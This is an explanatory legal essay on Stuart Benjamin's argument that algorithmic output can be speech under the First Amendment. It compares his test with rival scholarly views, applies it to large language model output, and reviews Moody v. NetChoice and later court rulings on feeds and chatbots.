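# Stuart Minor Benjamin's "Algorithms and Speech" and the regulation of generative AI output

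## What did Benjamin say makes an algorithm's output speech?

Stuart Minor Benjamin, a law professor at Duke University, published "Algorithms and Speech" in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2013. He asked whether the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which guarantees freedom of speech, applies when the government regulates a computer program's output, such as a page of search results or the order of stories on a news site. He answered that it usually does, because people made the choices that the program carries out.

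Legal scholars had been writing about machines and free speech since at least 1992, though much of the work, as *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, concerned search engines and recommendation systems. The question became more pressing after late 2022, when ChatGPT brought generative AI (programs that produce text or images in response to a prompt) into daily life and states began to regulate its output. If that output is speech, many of those laws are vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Benjamin's article gives a reason to think some of it is speech, subject to a condition about human beings that generative AI may or may not meet.

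### Coverage and protection

The First Amendment limits government, so a company does not violate it by deleting a customer's post, but a state that orders the deletion may.

A court hearing a free-speech claim faces two questions: whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all, which lawyers call coverage, and whether it shields the activity from the particular law, which they call protection. Coverage only obliges the government to justify the law. In *Machine Speech*, an article in the same issue as Benjamin's, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu takes the distinction from the philosopher Frederick Schauer, who insisted that covered acts are not always protected.

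If the First Amendment does not cover an activity, the government can regulate it for almost any sensible reason. A law that burdens a covered activity usually has to pass heightened scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding form, the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Courts use a milder form for many rules that burden speech without regard to its content, such as limits on the volume of a concert.

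Some kinds of speech also fall into long-standing exceptions to First Amendment protection. A familiar example is defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. According to a commentary in TIME, the exceptions also include criminal solicitation, false advertising, child pornography and incitement to imminent lawless action, and the government may restrict all of these whether they come from "a human, an algorithm, or a toaster". So a finding that a chatbot's output is speech would not make the chatbot's libels lawful. Benjamin's test addresses whether the First Amendment covers an algorithm's output, and it does not put algorithms beyond regulation.

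### The argument from existing case law

In *Algorithms and Speech*, Benjamin (2013) takes the Supreme Court's decisions as given and asks what follows from them by ordinary legal reasoning, rather than what free speech is for or what the First Amendment ought to cover in an age of computers. In his introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech*, he acknowledges that one could reject those decisions or read them narrowly, but he does not pursue that option.

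What do the decisions have in common? In every case where the Court has applied the First Amendment, Benjamin writes in a passage quoted in Duke Law Magazine's *AI and Speech*, "abridgement of substantive communication has been the issue". A substantive communication is content that conveys a message from a sender to others. The law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2014, breaks the idea down a little further: somebody must actually have sent a message, and it must be one that others could receive. Benjamin's claim is that the Court has never placed such a message outside the First Amendment. Kaminski calls this false as history but right about current law. (The Court held in 1915 that films were a business and not speech, and changed its mind in 1952.)

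The sender need not have written the material. A newspaper prints articles by outsiders and a cable company carries channels that other firms produce, but the Court treats both as speakers because each chooses what to offer. Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk had already argued in a 2012 white paper that search results resemble a newspaper's editorial choices. Benjamin went beyond this analogy, arguing that the First Amendment covers both newspapers and search engines because each sends a substantive message by selecting and arranging material.

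Benjamin treats a program as a means by which a person speaks. So long as people make the substantive editorial decisions, he argues, "inserting computers into the process does not eliminate the communication". Elsewhere in the article he writes that the use of an algorithm "doesn't mean that a machine is doing the talking", a line quoted in Mei's *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026).

Benjamin also considers how a court might exclude algorithms' output from protection, and finds that the obvious grounds would also exclude speech that nobody wants to leave unprotected. If algorithmic output is unprotected because corporations produce it, or because they produce it for profit, then so is most of the press. If the problem is automation, then most web pages, most online articles and all video games have automated parts. Excluding search engines but sparing everything similar would be arbitrary.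 A principled distinction would require "a radical revamping" of free-speech law, and he regards the coverage of algorithms as "too small a step" to justify that. The Supreme Court had also shown no willingness to create new exceptions, having refused one for depictions of animal cruelty in 2010 and one for violent video games sold to minors in 2011.

This argument is conditional, so how persuasive it is depends on the reader. Kaminski's complaint of an unstated bias towards the legal status quo seems fair to someone asking what the law should be. But a trial judge has to follow the Supreme Court whether or not its decisions rest on a good theory, so for her the condition is already met.

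### A search engine's ranking

When a person types "back pain" into Google, the results might put a hospital at the top and a seller of magnetic bracelets on page nine. No employee chose that order, but employees decided what makes a page worth showing, including how much links from other sites and freshness count and what marks a page as spam. Those are editorial decisions like the ones a magazine makes when it ranks hospitals. Through the ranking, the company sends a message, roughly that these pages deserve attention in this order, and the user can understand it as a ranking. The ranking therefore meets every element of the test and is covered.

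A law ordering Google to put a competitor's pages first would therefore face heightened scrutiny because it would change what Google tells its users, though the law might survive. A payroll tax on Google's engineers would raise no free-speech question. It also doesn't seem to matter if the software is borrowed. Slaw's *An Algorithm's Charter Rights*, a Canadian commentary, credits Benjamin with the point that a firm can use a common or open-source algorithm and still produce its own output.

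Lower courts had begun to rule this way. A federal court in Oklahoma held in 2003 that Google's page rankings had full First Amendment protection, and in 2014 a federal judge in New York reached a similar result for the Chinese search engine Baidu. In *Content Moderation and the First Amendment* (2026), Benjamin counts the Supreme Court as having agreed with him in *Moody v. NetChoice*, its 2024 case on social media feeds.

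Nobody at Google believes anything in particular about the ninth page of results for "back pain", but the engineers do believe that pages picked by their criteria will tend to be the useful ones. For the example to work, Benjamin has to assume that this general intention is enough to make them the senders of each particular list. That is plausible for a ranking formula that people wrote and tuned to their own idea of relevance. It becomes less plausible when the output follows less directly from what the designers decided.

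### Where the test stops

Benjamin says that an output with no substantive message is not speech. He reached this view in an earlier article, *Transmitting, Editing, and Communicating*, which asked whether rules about internet access regulate speech and concluded that the bare transmission of data does not count. A broadband company that relays a customer's email is no more its author than the post office would be. The federal appeals court in Washington later accepted the point. In *Providing Internet access isn't speech*, Benjamin explained that under the opposite view, judges would routinely strike down regulation of a large and growing share of economic life, simply because so much of it now involves transmitting data.

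In Benjamin's view, laws of general application also bind companies that speak through algorithms, just as labor law, tax law and most antitrust law bind newspapers without raising a First Amendment problem.

Benjamin tentatively offers two further limits, both in what he calls areas of "genuine uncertainty", for readers who worry that the First Amendment already reaches too far. The first concerns editorial decisions that are neither obvious nor communicated to the reader. If a service quietly slows or buries some material while its users assume it passes everything along, it is hard to say what message they have received. The company might have to disclose its editing before it could claim to be an editor. The second concerns laws that single out speakers but leave their speech alone, such as a special tax on search companies. To uphold such a law, a court would have to work around precedent,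 because the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983.

Benjamin's most important limit for generative AI concerns systems that are no longer anyone's tool (about pp. 1481-82). If a program became so independent that no human could be said to send its messages, its link to a human speaker might be too weak for First Amendment coverage. Kaminski objects that readers would lose just as much if the government censored such a system, and she agrees with another scholar, Bruce Boyden, that the border between a tool and an independent source of messages is very hard to draw. Slaw's commentator thought AI had already crossed that border, because a Google program wrote better machine-learning code than Google's own staff. But that doesn't show that the program decided on the message, since a program can write excellent code towards a goal that people have set.

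This limit is also evidence against Mei's recent reading of the article, in which Benjamin treats a program's output as speech because the First Amendment "has never required consciousness". That argument would be much broader, since it would cover a machine's output even if no person were behind it. Benjamin treats the output as speech because a person is speaking through the program, so the program itself need not be conscious. Mei's own footnotes support this narrower reading: one quotes the line about who is doing the talking, and another cites the article as support for the claim that coverage ends once no human is involved.

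### Wu's rival account

Wu agrees with Benjamin about the mail carrier and the phone company, but he thinks the message test fails in other cases, such as the car alarm. A program determines when a modern alarm sounds, and everyone within earshot understands its specific message. The alarm's sound would therefore count as speech under a test that requires only that a message be sent and understood. Wu takes this as proof that such a test is incomplete. He names a court decision on Google's rankings as the clearest statement of the test and says that Benjamin relies on a similar standard.

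Wu argues that Benjamin's account leaves out function. He reads the cases as containing an unstated doctrine under which courts withhold coverage from communication tied closely to some task. This doctrine excludes carriers and conduits, as well as tools, which he defines as works that use information to get something done, such as navigational charts and contracts. Software that mainly helps a user do something counts as a tool, because its designer has little room to express anything: "his ideas must bend to operations". Wu calls blog posts, newspapers and video games "speech products", meaning vessels for someone's ideas or consciously curated collections.

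The year before, Wu had written more bluntly in the *New York Times* that automated choices often "should not be considered 'speech' at all". In the law review article, he no longer treats automation alone as decisive, but he still thinks selection by an algorithm is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a speaker choose knowingly. Benjamin would say that the people who set the algorithm's criteria meet that requirement.

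The car alarm is a good objection, but I doubt it does as much damage as Wu supposes.

A noise ordinance applies to every loud device regardless of what its sound means, so it would very likely survive even if the First Amendment covered alarms. The two accounts differ on laws aimed at what a program tells people, such as a rule on which warnings a navigation app must give. Wu would usually leave the legislature free to pass such laws, while Benjamin would require a justification. Search engines are hard to classify under Wu's account, as he acknowledges, because a ranking both performs a task for the user and expresses a view about which pages are good.

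This disagreement reflects a difference in what Wu and Benjamin fear. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes Wu's remark that computers make "trillions of invisible decisions each day", any of which might become protected speech. Benjamin shares some of the worry that the First Amendment covers too much, but he does not think that narrowing it should start with algorithms.

### The test in 2020 and 2023

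Benjamin states the rule most plainly in *The First Amendment and Algorithms* (2020), a chapter for a Cambridge handbook. He writes that words or pictures that would be speech if a human produced them unaided are equally speech if they come from an algorithm that humans created. He adds that treatment as speech requires "substantive editing by a human being", whether or not an algorithm is involved.

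For a search engine the two sentences lead to the same result, since the people who built the algorithm also did the editing. But a human-made program might produce a paragraph that would plainly be speech if a person had typed it, even though no person made any substantive decision about what it says. The first sentence, taken alone, would cover that paragraph, while the second would not.

In 2023, Duke Law Magazine asked Benjamin about ChatGPT, and he said his argument still stood. He reasoned that humans could produce the same output given enough time, and that large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, "are not reasoning on their own" and are "still programs that are created by humans". He expected attempts to regulate them to raise the same First Amendment questions as attempts to regulate Google's algorithms.

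This was a sensible forecast of what companies would argue in court, but it is an incomplete application of his own test. Humans create every program, including the independent kind he set apart in 2013, so we cannot infer from human creation that a human edited the output. Whether a human did depends on what the people who build and use a language model decide about the text it produces.

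## Does the test reach text written by a large language model?

Before the user types anything, the developers of a large language model have made many decisions about how it will answer, but none of them chooses the sentences the user reads. Benjamin's test requires substantive editing by a human, so whether it reaches the model's output depends on whether those earlier decisions amount to editing.

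### What developers decide

Peter Salib describes how developers make a large language model in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Developers begin with a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers that turn one piece of text into another. They run an enormous amount of text through it, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers until the network produces coherent text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from the equivalent of about ninety million novels. Nobody wrote the resulting rules or understands them well enough to predict the answer to a new question.

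Developers then refine the model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a small, chosen body of text. A law firm might use its own memos. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people question the model and rate its answers for qualities such as truthfulness and danger, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Salib explains that the adjustments have to be small because large ones would damage the model's ability to write coherently. Some developers also write down rules of behavior. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, cite a 2022 method in which researchers gave a model a "constitution" with instructions on how to respond. Even then, the software usually adds some randomness when it answers, so the same question can produce different text.

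Choosing training data seems to me a weak basis for calling developers editors, except perhaps when they leave out a body of writing because they don't want the model to sound like it. Like editors, developers decide what to include. But a magazine's readers see the articles its editor selected, while a model's readers see new text that nobody selected. Developers also don't choose which patterns the network learns from the data.

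The ratings are a better candidate because a person reads an answer and judges it better or worse than it might have been, which is much of an editor's work. But the rater judges a sample, and the user later receives different text. Salib allows that rating might itself be expressive, though he prefers to compare the rater to a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe. That comparison works for ratings of spelling or arithmetic, but less well when the rater marks an answer down for what it says about abortion.

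Written rules come closest to Benjamin's own example. A search engineer decides that fresh pages should rank higher, and the program applies that decision to pages she has never seen. A developer who decides that a model should stay neutral on abortion does something similar, because the model will apply the decision, more or less reliably, to questions she has never seen. The model's output can't fail Benjamin's test merely because no human chose the particular sentence, since no human chose the particular search ranking either.

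The ranking formula that Benjamin had in mind determined the whole ranking, but the human decisions behind a language model account for only part of its output, and how much varies by topic. A rule about political neutrality determines something about an answer on abortion and almost nothing about an answer on the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that Salib uses as an example because presumably no engineer at OpenAI has thought about it. On this reasoning, the test would cover a model's output unevenly. Benjamin would want the government to justify a law that forced the model to take sides on abortion, because it would override a decision that people made, whereas a law about beetle facts would override nobody's decision. Most answers fall somewhere between these two examples, and a court couldn't tell from Benjamin's word "substantive" how much human contribution is enough.

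Salib notes that search engines now rely more on rules that software has learned for itself, which makes their results more like a language model's output than they were in 2013. Anyone who uses search as the easy case therefore has to address whether it still is one.

### Readers without a speaker

In a 2014 Jotwell review, Kaminski illustrates her objection about censoring an autonomous system with an imagined "Tolstoy Bot", whose novels readers cannot tell from a human's. Readers would regard a ban on the bot's novels as censorship, just as they would a ban on Tolstoy's, yet a test that requires a human speaker would leave the bot's novels outside the First Amendment. Kaminski concludes that focusing on the speaker may cover too little, by excluding what any reader would call speech, and too much, by including conduct merely because somebody claims to have a message.

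This objection concerns what the law ought to be. Kaminski accepts that a speaker-based approach may fit current case law best, so the Tolstoy Bot example doesn't show that Benjamin misread the cases. It illustrates the drawbacks his reading would have if machines came to write much of what people read. That prospect was remote in 2014 but no longer is.

Volokh and colleagues focus on the reader. They offer three grounds for protecting AI output: its creators' right to speak, its users' right to listen, and its users' right to speak. They do not cite "Algorithms and Speech", and their argument would succeed even if Benjamin's test failed.

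Their argument for creators' rights comes closest to Benjamin's. They argue that a company's choices about training data and human feedback influence what the model writes, much as a publisher's choice of reporters influences a newspaper. But they worry that this argument would protect too much, because a company also influences its speech by hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect every such decision. They mention the law professor Dan Burk, who compares AI output to patterns in clouds, where people may find a meaning that nobody put there. They reply that developers, unlike clouds, design their models to produce text that people will understand. They add that small groups sometimes tune a model carefully to express their own views, and that such a model may well be "a conduit for those people's ideas". They conclude that the question of creators' rights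 may be "hard", and that courts may not need to answer it.

Volokh and colleagues think courts could skip the question of whether anyone is speaking, because listeners have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver certain foreign political propaganda. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any. Listeners' interests also helped to persuade the Court to protect advertising in 1976 and corporate political speech in 1978. A ban on Aristotle's works would violate his readers' rights, even though dead people have no constitutional rights. So if a state restricted AI output that criticized the government, they argue, users could object whether or not anyone was speaking.

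The example is powerful, and it is hard to believe that a court would uphold such a law. However, the precedents do not fully support the argument, because they all involved messages that people had composed. Aristotle, who had no rights in 1965, wrote his books, foreign governments wrote their propaganda, and pharmacists wrote their advertisements. The only doubt in each case was whether the writer could claim the protection of the American Constitution.

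Both sides can draw on the advertising case, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy*. Volokh and colleagues quote the Court's statement that the protection is "to the communication, to its source and to its recipients both". Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, quote the same sentence but include its opening condition, "where a speaker exists".

The listeners' side has some historical support. Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors. If that is right, Volokh and colleagues rely on the older idea and Benjamin on the newer one, though a lower court has to apply the newer cases too.

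### The user as the speaker

Users also speak with the help of AI when they ask for a draft and edit it, or have a model fill a gap in their own text. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a video camera. Federal appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public because the recording is material for later speech, even though the camera is not speaking and its owner may not be either.

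Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, an essay he circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. He imagines a person who prompts an AI to produce material that the government has forbidden because of its viewpoint. The government is then regulating a person, and AI is "the person's instrument", a phrase Salib quotes. Sunstein also thinks the companies that own the models would have the same protection as if a human had written the output.

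Salib argues that asking for a text doesn't make it the requester's speech. In one example, Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty writes one that mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. The mistake is Betty's because she wrote the poem. (GPT-4 wrote the actual haiku at Salib's request.) If Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, the chant becomes her speech, but before that she is only the haiku's audience. A more detailed request, for an "evocative, sensuous" haiku, wouldn't change this.

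Benjamin's test leads to the same conclusion as Salib's argument, at least for short prompts, because a user who only asks a question hasn't edited the answer. But a user who goes through twenty drafts, keeps one and rewrites its ending has clearly made substantive editorial decisions. The result is covered as the user's speech, much as a newspaper speaks through the outside articles it prints. Such editing may be the least controversial way for AI-written text to satisfy the test. It is little help against a law that stops the model from producing the drafts, since that law takes effect before anyone has edited anything. The camera argument works better against such a law.

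### Salib's case against creators

Salib engages with Benjamin more closely than the other opponents do. He calls "Algorithms and Speech" perhaps the most comprehensive argument for treating algorithms' output as their creators' speech, and he allows that it may have been right about older software. He describes how Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo extended it in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argued that greater distance between a bot's creator and its output should not reduce First Amendment protection. That goes beyond Benjamin, who said in 2013 that the connection to a human could become too weak for protection.

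Salib builds on that concession. He argues, for two reasons, that modern generative AI is the kind of program Benjamin had set apart, one whose output "no longer reflects humans' decisions".

One argument concerns what creators are trying to do. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border officer in a totalitarian state, built it to say something about totalitarianism. The makers of GPT-4 wanted a system that could produce almost any statement. Most of its output concerns matters they know nothing about, and some of it contradicts what they believe. When Salib asked Anthropic's model Claude for its favorite Beatle, it answered Paul. That answer would not have been a malfunction even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George. Salib compares output that happens to match its makers' opinions to a stopped watch that shows the right time twice a day.

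Salib's other reason is technical. Even creators who wanted to speak through a model would struggle to do so, because feedback and fine-tuning work at too general a level. A model trained to hold Buddhist values would still talk about the weather and the history of the Yucatán. He compares training to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl later says she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not expressed love for Aunt Jennifer, whom she may dislike.

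The argument from purpose requires more than Benjamin's test does. An editor need not agree with what she publishes or know much about it, and an encyclopedia's editor may know no more about rootworms than an engineer at OpenAI does. A speaker also doesn't need one specific message. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade who had let in groups with no common theme. So when Salib says that a Buddhist model's output, taken as a whole, would not convey its creator's message, Benjamin could answer that the creator is still responsible for the Buddhist parts.

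The technical argument is harder to answer. The encyclopedia's editor chose someone to write about rootworms and could have read the entry before it went to press. Nobody at OpenAI chose the rootworm answer in any comparable sense. The comparison with a child leaves out that a company delivering text to paying subscribers looks more like a publisher than a parent does. But Benjamin's test depends on whether the company edits the text, not whether it sells it. Salib's use of the 2013 concession seems right for the large part of a model's output that no rule or rating was meant to shape, but too hasty for the rest.

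Salib argues that if neither creators nor users are speaking, nobody else with First Amendment rights is. The Supreme Court treats corporations as speakers only because people act through them, so a company cannot claim a message that none of its people sent. The model itself has no First Amendment rights. Salib points out that even Belgians in Belgium have none, though they are much more like the usual rights-holders than a model is.

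Salib would still limit what the government may do, because users have an interest in hearing what a model produces and the model is a useful tool for their own speech. Courts would review a law that burdens the tool under intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test. For a law that burdens listening, Salib thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest would be enough. He takes that standard from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The choice is doubtful because courts defer heavily to the government on who may enter the country, for reasons that have little to do with speech. The listeners won in *Lamont*, where nobody was seeking admission.

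### Must a speaker know what was said?

Austin and Levy, two practicing lawyers in California, propose a rule that would exclude much more. They think something counts as speech only if the speaker knows for certain what he has said when he says it. They call this "speech certainty" and find it in founding-era dictionaries, which defined speech as the utterance of thoughts, and in Supreme Court cases on editors, who know what they have put in the paper.

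Austin and Levy explain the rule with two imaginary websites that accept only pictures of plums. The programmer of PlumsUp writes an instruction to publish any image that is at least 70 percent purple, which picks out plums 78 percent of the time and lets some eggplants through. The programmer of PlumGPT trains a machine learning model that is right 88 percent of the time. Austin and Levy hold that the First Amendment protects only the first site's selection, even though the second is more accurate, because the first programmer wrote her rule and can explain its mistakes, while the second did not write the rule her model follows and cannot explain it. Their main concern is the software that social media companies use to rank and remove posts, but they extend the conclusion to machine learning generally, and so to language models. Their conclusion would also defeat the listeners' claim. Austin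 and Levy write that people may enjoy the sound of wind in the trees but have no First Amendment right to hear it, because it isn't speech.

They cite Benjamin mostly in passing, as one of the scholars who established that the output of traditional code is protected. They agree with him about that but disagree with anyone who would extend the conclusion to machine learning.

The historical evidence for their rule is thin. In 1791 people spoke, wrote or printed, and in each case they knew what they had said. Because no other kind of speech was possible then, we can't tell from this whether the law required speakers to know what they had said. The plum example also undermines the word "certainty". Neither programmer has seen the pictures on her site. The PlumsUp programmer is certain only that her pictures satisfy her rule, and the PlumGPT programmer is equally certain that hers satisfied her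 model. They differ in who wrote the rule. Austin and Levy even accept a dice game from 1792 that composed music by chance, though its inventor could not have known which tune a player would get.

Benjamin also cares who wrote the rule, but his test asks whether people made the substantive editorial decisions, and an editor can make those and still be surprised by the result. Someone who trains a model to recognize plums for a website, checks its choices and retrains it when it lets in eggplants has decided that the site will show plums, which is probably enough under his test. A large language model is a harder case because there is no single kind of content that its developers want it to produce.

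Austin and Levy are more persuasive about the exceptions to free-speech protection. The law punishes defamation partly to deter it, and deterrence works only on people who can choose their words. Several of the exceptions also depend on the speaker's state of mind. For example, the government can punish incitement only if the speaker intended to produce lawless action. Salib asks whose intention a court would examine when a model writes the inciting sentence, and Kaminski's review raised the same problem in 2014. This problem counts against covering AI output on listeners' interests alone, because a court would then have to apply exceptions that depend on a speaker's state of mind to a sentence no person had thought of.

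### Benjamin's reply in 2026

Benjamin returned to the subject on May 6, 2026, in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy titled "Content Moderation and the First Amendment". His chapter for an Oxford University Press book on platform regulation in the United States and Europe has the same title. He grants that many people dislike the case law on algorithms "for understandable reasons", and calls the prospect of courts striking down laws on websites' algorithmic decisions "arguably unsettling". On AI, he argues against the listener-based argument. He says First Amendment law would expand if it covered messages produced without meaningful human involvement because their audience has an interest in them, and he favors caution about expanding it this way.

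This sounds like a retreat from 2023, when he told his law school's magazine that his argument still held for ChatGPT because humans had created it. But he still starts from the Supreme Court's decisions and resists changing them. In 2013 he found that leaving algorithms out would mean rewriting those decisions, and he now finds that including messages without a human sender would mean adding to them. The same respect for precedent that made him look like a friend of the technology companies in 2013 therefore puts him closer to Salib on a fully autonomous system.

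It is less clear whether the two statements agree about ChatGPT itself. They agree if training a model, rating its answers and writing its rules count as meaningful human involvement. In that case, ChatGPT passes the test, and the caution applies to more independent systems, such as the Tolstoy Bot. If that work does not count, the 2023 answer was wrong. The 2026 wording is the better guide to Benjamin's test because it concerns human involvement in the message, not who built the machine.

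## Does Moody v. NetChoice bear Benjamin out, and what have courts said about chatbots?

A year after Benjamin's article appeared, Judge Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, reasoned much as Benjamin had in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). Eight New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China had sued Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, because it left their work out of its results. Furman dismissed the suit, comparing Baidu to a newspaper editor choosing which opinions to print. He thought it made no difference that software produced the results, because people had written the software and built their own judgments into it.

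The writers made this an easy case by accusing Baidu of designing its software to keep pro-democracy material out. Furman therefore did not need to ask whether a person had made an editorial decision. He did not decide whether the First Amendment protects every search result, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Moody*

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two state laws passed in 2021. Florida's law applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. Among other things, it barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas's law applied to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Both laws also required platforms to explain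 removals to the affected users.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought a facial challenge to each law, attacking the law as a whole. One federal appeals court kept the relevant parts of Florida's law on hold. Another let Texas's law stand, reasoning that a platform's decisions about which posts to show are "not speech" at all.

The Justices unanimously set aside both rulings and sent the cases back. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, a challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Nobody had made that comparison, and the parties had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, although the laws might also affect how Gmail filters email or how the online marketplace Etsy displays customer reviews.

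Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, went further than the Court had to and explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds, because she expected the court in the Texas case to repeat its mistake otherwise. She reviewed earlier decisions in which a newspaper, a utility company's newsletter, cable operators and a parade had compiled other people's speech, and the Court had treated the compilation as expression in its own right. By contrast, a shopping mall that had to admit leafleters and law schools that had to host military recruiters had no message of their own for the law to interfere with.

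Kagan treated Facebook and YouTube like a newspaper. Both companies publish standards listing the content they disfavor, such as hate speech and misinformation about vaccines, and they "write algorithms to implement those standards". Texas's law would override those choices. Texas could not justify the law as a way to correct the balance of opinion on the platforms, because the government may not adjust private speech for that purpose.

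This is very close to Benjamin's argument. People decide what belongs in the feed, a program carries out the decision, and the result is speech. Kagan also suggested that delivering direct messages may involve too little editorial choice to create an expressive product, which resembles Benjamin's distinction between editing and merely transmitting.

### Did the Court "squarely" agree with him?

In May 2026, Benjamin wrote of his 2013 argument that the Court had "squarely so stated" in the context of social media platforms' algorithmic prioritization of content. With that qualification, the claim is accurate. "Stated" is also a better word than "held" here, because lawyers disagree about whether the Court held it.

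Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the decision to send the cases back, wrote that the majority opinion held only that the facial challenge failed, and that the rest was dicta, remarks that lower courts need not follow. He had a point, since Kagan wrote that the Court was vacating the rulings for reasons "separate from the First Amendment merits". But she wrote the passage to guide the courts that would rehear the cases, and a lower court that ignored it could expect to be reversed.

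Later commentators describe the decision differently depending on which of these facts they stress. *First Amendment Inversion*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, says the Court turned away the platforms' lawsuit but endorsed their main claim about speech. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) says the Court declined to decide whether such laws violate the First Amendment. That piece presents the work of the law professors Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein, who think the doctrine of editorial discretion distorts the whole debate. If they persuaded the courts, Benjamin's test would lose much of its support, because it depends on identifying editorial decisions.

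Kagan's account of the precedents had six votes, including her own. The part that applied them to the feeds had five, because Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, wrote separately about the limits of the reasoning. Huddleston (2026) points out in the *George Mason Law Review* that the Justices did not agree on whether algorithms are a platform's expression.

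### What the Justices said about automation

Kagan limited her reasoning in footnote 5, where she wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they seem to want without regard to any independent content standard. Facebook's standards include judgments about which posts deserve promotion, regardless of who sees them. A feed based only on clicks and viewing time might involve no such judgments. The majority opinion therefore supports Benjamin's claim that software can carry a human editor's message, and it leaves open the case where people set the software's goal but have no view about the posts.

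Of all the opinions, Barrett's comes closest to Benjamin's whole test, because she would cover software that carries out a human decision and doubts coverage where that decision is missing. In her first example, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. She wrote that the First Amendment protects that choice, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with no person involved. In her second, a feed just shows each user whatever the algorithm expects that user to like, and she thought the First Amendment might apply differently. In her third, a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content, leaving a large language model to determine what is hateful. She asked whether any person had then made an expressive choice, and suggested that technology may weaken the connection between the deletion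 and a person's right to decide what to express.

In her third example, an owner who asks a model to remove hateful posts has made a decision, since other sites leave such posts up. A law forbidding their removal would override that decision, and Benjamin's test would probably require the state to justify it. But the owner has not decided exactly which posts count as hateful. If the model removes a borderline post that the owner would have kept, it is hard to say whose judgment a law against that removal would overrule.

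Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, was more skeptical. He wrote that newspaper editors are real people, while algorithms do most of the sorting on social media, using factors that the platforms "have not revealed and may not even know". He quoted a remark that even the programmers of AI systems don't really understand why their models decide as they do. He asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones, and whether the Court should "at least think about this".

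Alito's complaint about hidden factors resembles one of Benjamin's tentative limits, which concerns editing that a company never tells its readers about. Alito's complaint about programmers who cannot explain their models is closer to Austin and Levy's demand for certainty, which Benjamin's test does not include.

On the day of the ruling, Eugene Volokh presented the two passages together in Reason's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. He had argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, but he acknowledged that the Justices had raised important questions and predicted that lower courts would consider them.

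Even the passages in *Moody* that favor the platforms are about posts that people wrote. A Facebook post has a human author even if nobody chose its place in the feed, but a chatbot's answer has no such author. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* accordingly lists the output of language models among the questions the Court left open.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that *Moody* still protects AI companies, because a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets objectives for the model's behavior and shapes its guardrails (the rules on what it should refuse or avoid). Corbin Barthold works at TechFreedom, a technology policy group, and filed a brief on NetChoice's side in the case. His argument is good for guardrails, because a list of things a chatbot must not say is a lot like Facebook's Community Standards. It is weaker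 for the rest of what the chatbot writes. Kagan noted that an organization may be engaged in expression when it performs one function but not another, so a company could have a protected right to its guardrails without being the speaker of every answer the chatbot gives.

### How lower courts have used footnote 5

Lower courts soon had to consider the feeds that Kagan had set aside. In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok, claiming among other things that it designed its recommendations to be addictive to young users. TikTok replied that its recommendations are protected speech. According to Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a Harvard Law School student note, at least ten of the attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to have their suits dismissed.

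Several judges relied on the footnote. A judge in the District of Columbia had quoted it in September 2024 when refusing to dismiss a similar suit against Meta. In New York, the judge said the state was attacking what it described as "the editorial choices of the user", not TikTok's own. A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person could see the feed as reflecting the user's choices rather than anything TikTok wished to express. Other judges avoided the question by treating features such as endless scrolling as product design.

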